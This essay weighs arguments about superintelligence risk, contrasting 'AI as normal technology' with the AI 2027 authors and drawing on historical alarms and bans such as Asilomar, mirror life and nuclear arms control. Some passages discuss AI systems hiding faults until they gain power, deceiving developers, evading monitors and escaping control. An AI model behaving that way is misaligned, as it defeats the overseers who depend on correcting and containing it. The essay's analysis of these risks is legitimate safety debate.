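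Good's argument shows that AI systems could take part in improving AI, but not that the improvement would speed up. Whether it would depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the speed of research, and each further doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last. Because research is now twice as fast, the second doubling takes nine months, and the third takes less than seven. The intervals shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into four years, until research reached some physical limit. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows.

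Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Some of the work may also be impossible to speed up. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the research instantly, but the last tenth took people as long as before, research would go only ten times faster.

The best reason to think that superintelligence would differ in kind from other technologies is that it could take over the work of inventing, which no earlier invention could do. A reactor's chain reaction sustains itself, but it produces only more of the same reaction. A virus can become more infectious as it copies itself, but only through occasional copying errors, not by design. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, and within hours it was stronger than the best existing chess program. But people had written its learning method, and AlphaZero could not invent a better one.

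It could also make competition more dangerous. Tan models a race in which the first developer of AGI gains almost everything and the second gets nothing. In a simplified version of his reasoning, *V* is the prize, *p* is the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe, and *D* is the cost of the catastrophe to each competitor. A developer who deploys first can expect

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*

and one who lets a rival deploy first can expect −*pD*. The difference between the two is (1 − *p*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*. However terrible the catastrophe, it gives neither competitor a reason to let the other go first.

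This result assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. If both sides could hold back, they would avoid the catastrophe, so its size would matter a great deal. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. He also thinks his model plausibly applies beyond AI, to autonomous weapons and to research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

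### The gorilla problem

The last part of the argument concerns whether humans could keep control in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their future depends on what people decide. By the 1980s, only a few hundred mountain gorillas were left, largely because people had cleared their forests and hunted them. There are now more than a thousand because other people protected them.

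Less capable parties have no good record of controlling far more capable ones. Reactors and viruses are dangerous, but engineers understand the reactors they run, and doctors can plan, which viruses can't do. Grandmasters lose to chess programs but can easily control them, because the programs are better only at chess.

There are some apparent exceptions. Babies get their parents to do a great deal for them, as Geoffrey Hinton often points out. But parents do it because they care about the baby, so this is successful alignment, not control. Kings have often employed ministers cleverer than themselves, but the difference was small, and the ministers needed the cooperation of others who might prefer the king. The rabies virus can make a dog bite, but it evolved that ability over an immense number of generations of trial and error, and people would not have that long.

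The comparison with gorillas also has a weakness, because AI developers design their systems, choose what they learn and test them in isolation, while gorillas did none of this with humans. The gorilla problem is good evidence that a large difference in ability can be decisive when the more capable party has its own goals. It provides little evidence about whether the makers of such a party could choose its goals well or limit what it could do.

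### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, is the most developed case against this view. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but they deny that it will resemble a separate species. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

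They distinguish several processes that people often lump together as "AI progress". Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, companies turn those methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Methods may improve very fast, but the other processes depend on human habits, institutions and law, and take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned whole factories around the motors.

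Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a clue only after someone suspects an infection.

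AlphaZero could learn chess in hours because losing a simulated game does no damage. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but developing them took more than two decades because each improvement allowed only a slightly riskier trial on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to be more like driving than chess. If AI has to learn from drug trials or economic policy, societies will not let it run experiments as fast as it can design them.

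Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another of those tools. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people using AI, and they consider superintelligence, as others usually conceive it, incoherent.

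Chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan expects few other tasks to be like that. Human chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, while medical research is limited by what anyone knows, and faster thinking doesn't supply missing data. As an example of a failed prediction, he cites Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. The number of radiologists is now projected to grow for decades, even though nobody has identified an ability at which they outperform AI.

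Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. For the persuasion prediction, they do not count an experiment in which a chatbot persuades people to give money to charity, since people often do that willingly.

Their third argument is that a capable AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it gains power. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would concentrate on preventing it from gaining power. Those who fear superintelligence mostly expect it to gain power anyway, so they put their hopes in giving it the right goals.

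Narayanan and Kapoor describe many ways to limit a system's power without approving its every action. Auditors can examine it before and during use. Other programs can monitor it and stop it when it crosses a set limit. Engineers can give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable systems supervise it. Nuclear plants already work somewhat like this. Automatic tools handle anything that must happen very quickly, and people are in charge of the whole plant.

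Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give a badly flawed system much responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. A system might hide its faults until it had more power, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They see deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside the system and use other AI systems to detect it.

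### Their later updates

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so there are many chances to step in. They added that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles are outside the machine and a better technical design can't remove them. But they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

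In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) challenged a different part of Kapoor and Narayanan's theory. He agreed with them about the economy, where growth was ordinary and American unemployment was below 5 per cent. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal, because AI gains abilities that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in May that extraordinary restrictions have serious drawbacks and that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, since it has no bottleneck as hard to get around as enriched uranium. They would rather strengthen society's defences.

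In their reply, they also conceded that the slowness of organisations does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new tool without a committee's approval. A system that escaped from its developers would not have to wait for hospitals to rewrite their procedures either. The forty years that electric motors took to transform factories are good evidence that AI will transform them slowly too, but poor evidence of how long a misaligned system would need to do serious harm.

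### The reply from the AI Futures Project

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon outperforms people at almost everything.

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast it is adopted. Hospitals may never have installed a good AI tool for sepsis, but in a survey he cites, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures include many minor uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year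 before.

The only essential users of AI in Alexander's scenario are AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces, so the argument about doctors matters less than it seems. The companies are skilled at using AI and not heavily regulated, so he sees little to stop them from quickly using their latest models in research. If the danger comes from inside a laboratory, how fast the rest of the economy adopts AI is almost irrelevant.

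Alexander also sees no reason to think that human ability is near the limit of what is possible. He compares that assumption to seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. Self-driving cars needed decades to learn to drive, but teenagers learn in a few months, so the task doesn't inherently take that long. Future systems might learn from far less experience.

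He answers the charge that superintelligence is incoherent by saying that size is hard to define too. It is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence has no single scale, but a weaker one to the claim that people can use AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed this second point. They said they had always compared machines with people using all their tools, whose abilities grow as the tools improve, rather than with unaided brains.

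But that argument assumes that the tools work for their users. In chess, a person with a computer can hold off another computer because their own reliably plays to win for them. Someone defending a power grid against a misaligned AI system would also depend on AI, perhaps on a copy of the same model. If people can't check that AI's advice, it controls most of what the team can do.

Alexander makes a similar point about control. The measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend work well against ordinary criminals, but he thinks a superintelligence would be more like a hostile intelligence service. The CIA has to worry about whether its own staff are Russian spies, however good its password rules are. He accepts that control is valuable while systems are close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better.

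They also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. Alexander recalls that in early 2020 some people said a worldwide pandemic was too speculative to act on. He is right that uncertainty is not a reason to act as if a danger were absent. But the coronavirus was already spreading and people could count the cases, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

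Other critics object to the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan predicts that chief executives will hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. An executive who nearly always follows an AI system's advice still has formal control of the company, but it is unclear how much that control would matter if the executive disagreed with the advice.

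### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt, act on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. This is slightly weaker than superintelligence.

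Everyone who signed agrees that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI takes over one task, people can usually move to another, and when it speeds up one part of research, some other part holds the work back. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Strong AGI would be better than people at moving to new tasks as old ones disappeared.

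The statement gives the *AI 2027* authors' median estimates for strong AGI as 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon. They think it would have to learn from the outside world, at the outside world's pace, so training bigger models in a laboratory would not be enough to produce it. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

The two camps agree that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. Both also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and want governments to watch for one. They agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine better than people at everything will not arrive by the route that Alexander and his colleagues expect, but they do not claim that people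 could live comfortably beside one.

### Companies and states

Some people object that humanity already lives with superhuman agents, namely companies and governments. No individual could build an airliner or run a national tax system alone. Companies pursue profit even when many of their employees would prefer something else, and they often resist correction. The novelist Charles Stross has described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. If society can restrain companies with courts, taxes and competition, perhaps it could restrain an AI system in the same way.

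History is only partly reassuring on this. The East India Company began as a trading firm and conquered much of India with its own army. The British Parliament eventually brought the company under control, but it had 85 years to do so. It started regulating the company in 1773 and took over its territories in 1858, after famines, wars and a huge rebellion.

The company could be beaten partly because it consisted of people. Its soldiers could mutiny, its clerks could leak documents, and its directors had to live in the society that their critics governed. A company can make decisions only as fast as its people can meet. It also needs workers and customers, so human extinction would ruin it. An AI system that could run and repair its own machines would have none of these weaknesses.

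Large groups are not superhuman at everything, either. Organisations are excellent at work that people can divide up, but they can't combine a thousand ordinary ideas into one brilliant one. In 1999 Kasparov played chess over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won, although the World played far better than most of its members could have alone.

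The comparison does show that the definition of superintelligence is vague, since a machine could outperform every individual without outperforming a large organisation. Such a machine would be less dangerous than people who make the argument usually assume. But it might not stay a single machine for long, because developers can copy a finished model thousands of times. The copies could form an organisation of their own, without the human employees who have often restrained the organisations they worked for.

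### How close anyone is to building one

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. He thinks that many technical advances are missing and that larger language models will not supply them. Companies hope their models will discover the missing advances, but he regards that hope as a way to talk about science fiction without discussing technical details.

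AI's history gives him some support. In 1956 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, hoped for significant progress from ten people working for two months. But scientists have also been far too pessimistic. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

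Developers also don't need to understand how an ability works before a network acquires it, whereas Szilard understood the nuclear chain reaction when he thought of it. That makes not knowing how to build a superintelligent AI less reassuring than not knowing how to build a bridge would be.

By late 2026 the evidence of AI's progress was uneven. Turner told the NDTV summit that OpenAI's internal models had solved several decades-old mathematical problems after a few hours' work. He considered AI "in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics, but said it still fell short in aspects of common sense. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, said he believed that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams reported the claim.

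Mathematics suits AI because other mathematicians or a computer can check a finished proof. Success there is weaker evidence that AI can succeed in politics or business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether an answer was right. It also doesn't refute Newport, who claims these companies can't create a superintelligence and notes that other AI systems already beat people at games.

AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to around 600 dollars by late August. engineering87 noted that Anthropic has also used internal figures to argue that AI is speeding up AI development. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the leading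 laboratories' effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of these workers would be machines.

These figures show heavy use, and they come from companies that sell the tools. A researcher can spend 600 dollars a day on agents without making discoveries any faster. Willison's best guess was that spending jumped in late July because staff got access to a stronger model. That would mean they found it worth using, but it wouldn't show how much it helped.

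Demonstrations of long projects have similar limits. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that public versions of simple operating systems are easy to find online, and that Google had not released the code. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

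Standard tests have become less informative as well. The joint statement predicted that AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but that even in 2029 a system might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between test scores and useful work is very large, while *AI 2027* treats some tests, especially those on AI research, as good evidence of what is coming.

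Taken together, these measures show systems that already exceed nearly everyone in some fields, remain unreliable in others, and do a growing share of the work in the laboratories that make them. They do not show that a superintelligence exists or that anyone is about to build one. The philosopher Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about direction with a claim about speed. Newport's objection is more convincing against the claim about speed. He still wants someone to intervene, because he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence makes companies reckless.

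### What the disagreement comes down to

The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI systems doing research can produce much better AI systems without long experience of the outside world. Both accept that a system may have the wrong goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would not trust any system with great power if it outperformed people in every field, and they agree that the arrival of such a system within a decade would overturn their framework. They are confident in their framework because they think no laboratory can build such a system by automating its own work.

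If AI's abilities spread through one field after another, slowly enough for people to learn from failures, the danger will differ from that of earlier technologies mostly in degree. But if AI research can largely run without people, a company could go from useful agents to a machine that outperforms everyone before the rest of society has had much experience with either. The best evidence about which is more likely would be a direct measurement, by people with no stake in the answer, of how much faster AI improves when AI does more of the research.

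## What earlier alarms and earlier bans show

Nobody has made that measurement yet, so people often judge the alarm about AI by how earlier alarms turned out, and many of those were false. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the alarm about AI is mostly an ordinary fear of change. He argued this in "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear", an April 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

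### Fear of the future

In four decades among futurists, Hanson has noticed that most people feel vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail. Then they become deeply uncomfortable, and usually reassure themselves that it is all science fiction. ChatGPT made it harder to dismiss the future this way, because anyone could talk to a machine and imagine similar ones doing many kinds of jobs.

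Hanson argues that the future would alarm people even without AI. Cultures can differ enormously, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People's descendants would then soon hold very different values, which would make them "misaligned" in the language of AI safety. Some people now alive might have to deal with descendants more powerful than they are.

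He compares this with the scenario his readers fear most, in which one AI system rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He finds the two futures very similar, except that in the AI scenario the successors are machines, the change comes implausibly fast, and a single conqueror is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans.

Hanson also thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world if they had seen them coming. About fifty years ago, the public pictured a future of nuclear energy unusually clearly and in effect voted against it. He thinks much the same has happened to human genetic engineering. He fears that if the world stops AI, it will also stop the next big change, and the one after that, "until progress grinds to a halt".

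One reader replied that many people who fear superhuman AI, including Yudkowsky, welcome new technologies in general. Another pointed out that Hanson barely mentions that everybody dies in one of his two futures. The second reply is better. Hanson grants that nobody can count on a peaceful retirement in the other future either, but people in that future would still have grandchildren, even if those grandchildren had strange values. He also complains that those who expect worse from AI than from human descendants can't explain why, but they do argue that training might give a machine goals that no human culture has ever had.

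In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson explains why he expects AI systems to behave. He expects many organisations to supply competing systems and to test them carefully, because most failures would hurt them and their customers. He also thinks that fear of punishment keeps the peace among people more than kindness does. Working adults could kill the retired and take their savings, but anyone who started this would have to worry about being next. Hanson expects AI systems to face the same threats. That may be true of systems that police, courts and rival systems can defeat, but threats would do little to deter a system that nobody can punish.

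Even if Hanson is right about why people are afraid, they may still be in danger. The fear of heights, for example, is instinctive, but heights are still dangerous.

### Some false alarms

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied, aged 6 to 16, were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She thought that many consumed these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink", and she expected lasting damage to their health. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940, so she was describing a large part of a generation. The worry about radio practically disappeared as that generation grew up.

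In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) uses Preston's study to introduce a pattern she thinks repeats with each new medium. First a technology spreads, and people connect it with whatever already worries them about the young. Politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat the new technology as unrelated to the last one. Before they finish, another technology arrives and people move on to it.

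Television followed this pattern. An American task force concluded that violent programmes were a major contributor to the country's violence, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive. From the mid-1990s, violent crime by American teenagers fell steeply while the number of screens in their homes rose. Pessimists Archive's *Too Much Too Much* records that, before radio and television, newspapers blamed cheap adventure stories for turning boys into criminals.

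In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) tested one explanation for such alarms. In December 2019 they gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which were corrupting the young. About 73 per cent chose social media, but 5 per cent chose radio and 2 per cent chose novels. People were 56 per cent more likely to blame something if they had not grown up with it, and the difference remained after Protzko and Schooler allowed for age.

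The question told people that children appeared to be in decline, which probably encouraged them to look for something to blame. Protzko and Schooler also make no claim about which items are harmful. Still, nobody over about ten grew up with ChatGPT, so their result is a good reason to distrust an adult's first unease about AI. It gives less reason to distrust the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for decades before he began to warn about them.

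Few of these panics concerned the end of the world, but one later alarm did. In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that it would create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. The judge dismissed the case. The collider produced its first collisions in November 2009 and has not caused the disaster they feared.

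### What a record of false alarms is worth

A false alarm should lower people's confidence in the next one, but how much depends on how readily the people behind the new alarm raise them. Suppose, for illustration, that one major technology in a hundred is catastrophic, and that nine out of ten catastrophic technologies cause an alarm. If half of all harmless technologies also cause one, an alarm raises the chance of catastrophe only from 1 per cent to just under 2. If only one harmless technology in fifty causes an alarm, the chance rises to about 31 per cent. The record of nervous parents and newspaper editors is therefore a good reason to discount their warnings, but a weaker reason to discount warnings from people who have welcomed nearly every other invention.

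Collections of old panics are also a biased sample, because people collect the ones that now seem funny. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) mentions asbestos, the insecticide DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Their inventors meant to help, few people listened to their critics, and millions suffered. In 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after handling the lead additive for petrol, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison everyone else. The makers suspended sales for about a year and then resumed them. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

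People can learn from leaded petrol because most of them survived it. But as Elmore noted, nobody would be left to count an extinction. Any record of extinction alarms can therefore contain only false alarms. If a thousand inhabited planets each developed 20 technologies, and each technology had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 122 planets would survive. Historians on every surviving planet would report 20 alarms and no disasters, just as they would if the technologies had been harmless.

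Philosophers disagree about how much the survivors can infer. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, if there were also a thousand planets with harmless technologies, about nine out of ten surviving historians would live on those, so survival would be some evidence of safety. But the first true alarm about extinction would also come after nothing but false ones, so a run of false alarms cannot show that the next one is false, especially if the next technology is unlike the others.

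Evidence that doesn't depend on survival is more useful. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who both now take part in the debate about AI, looked for such evidence in 2005, when people were worried about earlier particle accelerators. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays strike planets with more energy than any accelerator can produce. Tegmark and Bostrom replied that the Earth's survival proved little, for the reason the historians illustrate, so they used its age instead. If such collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. They calculated that these disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. AI has no equivalent natural experiment that has run safely for billions of years.

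### Scientists who stopped part of their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus, SV40, causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Other scientists began to worry too as methods of joining DNA from different species improved.

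In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had recently shown how to splice genes and move them into bacteria, so they were asking for a pause in work they had made possible. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

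About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and to keep postponing a few, such as those using highly dangerous germs. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The American National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. By 1982 diabetics in the United States could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

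People who call Asilomar a false alarm can cite James Watson, who signed the letter and later regretted it. But the pause lasted about eight months, scientists were able to assess the danger without causing an epidemic, and rules that proved too strict were easy to loosen. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the work was publicly funded, whereas a pause on AI would have to bind companies that expect to earn enormous sums. Scientists could also study the danger using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe to study in a similar way.

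The warning about mirror life resembles the call to ban superintelligence more closely. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one in small steps, but a laboratory might eventually make one. In 2019 the American government awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

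In December 2024, 38 scientists asked everyone to stop working towards mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain how such a bacterium might cause a disaster. Bacteria constantly get into the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. To do so, it has to recognise molecules by their shape and cut proteins into pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and perhaps plants.

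Mirror bacteria might also spread outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They would find less food than ordinary bacteria, but some nutrients have no left or right form, and many places have enough of these for common bacteria to grow. Doctors could develop mirror antibiotics to treat some patients, but nobody could use them across whole forests and oceans. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily.

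Nobody has made a mirror cell, so the evidence comes from mirror molecules, and Adamala and colleagues call their analysis uncertain. Most of them doubted the danger at first. The signatories include two Nobel laureates, and several of the signatories had hoped to create mirror bacteria. Common Dreams reports that Kate Adamala was working on a mirror cell until she changed course in 2023.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked governments and funders to rule out research aimed at creating them, and to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They want research on individual mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions, since some could become long-lasting drugs. Tegmark similarly supports AI tools but opposes superintelligence. People can evidently be sincere in supporting a field while asking for one part of it to stop.

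The response was encouraging but informal. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. Nearly 100 other researchers, funders and policymakers joined the call after a February 2025 meeting, also held at Asilomar. Governments have moved more slowly, and *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) found that they had not yet set out any policy. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start on laws and treaties now, because these take so long.

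RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear does not apply to mirror life. Once one laboratory made a viable organism, knowledge of how to do it could spread quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same argument about superintelligence.

However, scientists found mirror bacteria much easier to give up. The expected benefits were small, and chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Nearly $4 million is trivial beside what companies spend on AI. The scientists could also describe the danger step by step, which Nielsen thinks people can reasonably demand of those who warn about superintelligence. They persuaded their colleagues with a 300-page technical report about molecules that chemists can already make and test. Nobody can yet write a comparable report about how a superintelligence would behave.

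### Bill Joy's call to give up far more

Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and wrote much of an important version of the Unix operating system. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, he warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or an intelligent robot might copy itself. Building one would not require the rare materials or huge factories that nuclear weapons do, and in many cases knowledge would be enough.

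Joy proposed "relinquishment", his term for limiting humanity's pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had voluntarily given up biological weapons. He never specified exactly which knowledge he meant, but it included parts of all three fields. Adamala and colleagues, by contrast, could name the two things that nobody should make and leave chemists free to do the rest.

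Nobody took up Joy's proposal. Self-copying nanomachines remain hypothetical, but geneticists went on to develop gene therapies and the vaccines that saved millions of lives in the Covid pandemic. A broad ban on dangerous genetic knowledge might well have prevented some of that medicine. But people still worry about engineered germs, as Joy did, and the main objection to his plan is that it was too broad.

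In 2002 Bostrom, who cited Joy, doubted that bans could work against such dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes Bostrom's argument that probably nobody can prevent a technology with great commercial potential. With nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal". Bostrom wanted people to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he counted superintelligence as protective. He wrote that it had its own dangers, but people would have to face those anyway, and getting it early would help against the other dangers.

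One of the best-known writers on human extinction regarded nanotechnology as a threat and superintelligence as part of the solution. Nielsen suspects that few people would class superintelligence that way today. This change might reflect better arguments, or which technology people happened to be talking about. It should slightly worry anyone who is sure that superintelligence is the one exception.

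Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss imperfect bans. A lock won't stop a determined burglar, but people are still better off with one. He suggests that public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any formal ban, by making them expensive to develop. Hanson regrets the same episode, which he sees as the public refusing progress. Yudkowsky and Soares, who support nuclear energy, can agree with Nielsen that public opposition works and with Hanson that people used it on the wrong technology.

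### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest earlier case of an invention that could destroy civilisation, and they too surprised the people who built them. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert added to the blast. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Fortunately, Nielsen notes, physicists had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, the danger for which Compton reportedly set his limit.

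The first attempt to control atomic weapons was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The two countries never agreed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads, and it still has roughly 12,000. Nielsen says that is enough to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people.

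Later agreements did better. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The same year, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, partly because a 1968 treaty limited their spread and partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. No country has used one in war for 81 years.

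Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, when it became clear that Germany was not building one. He hadn't turned against nuclear physics, and he went on to study the medical uses of radiation. He also helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Nielsen credits those meetings with helping to make the nuclear treaties possible.

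Luck helped as well. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve launching a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a computer's report of American missiles was false. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would still be 44 per cent, but for a thousand years it would be about 1 in 23,000. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the long peace has made governments complacent about nuclear deterrence, and that apparent success in controlling AI could do the same.

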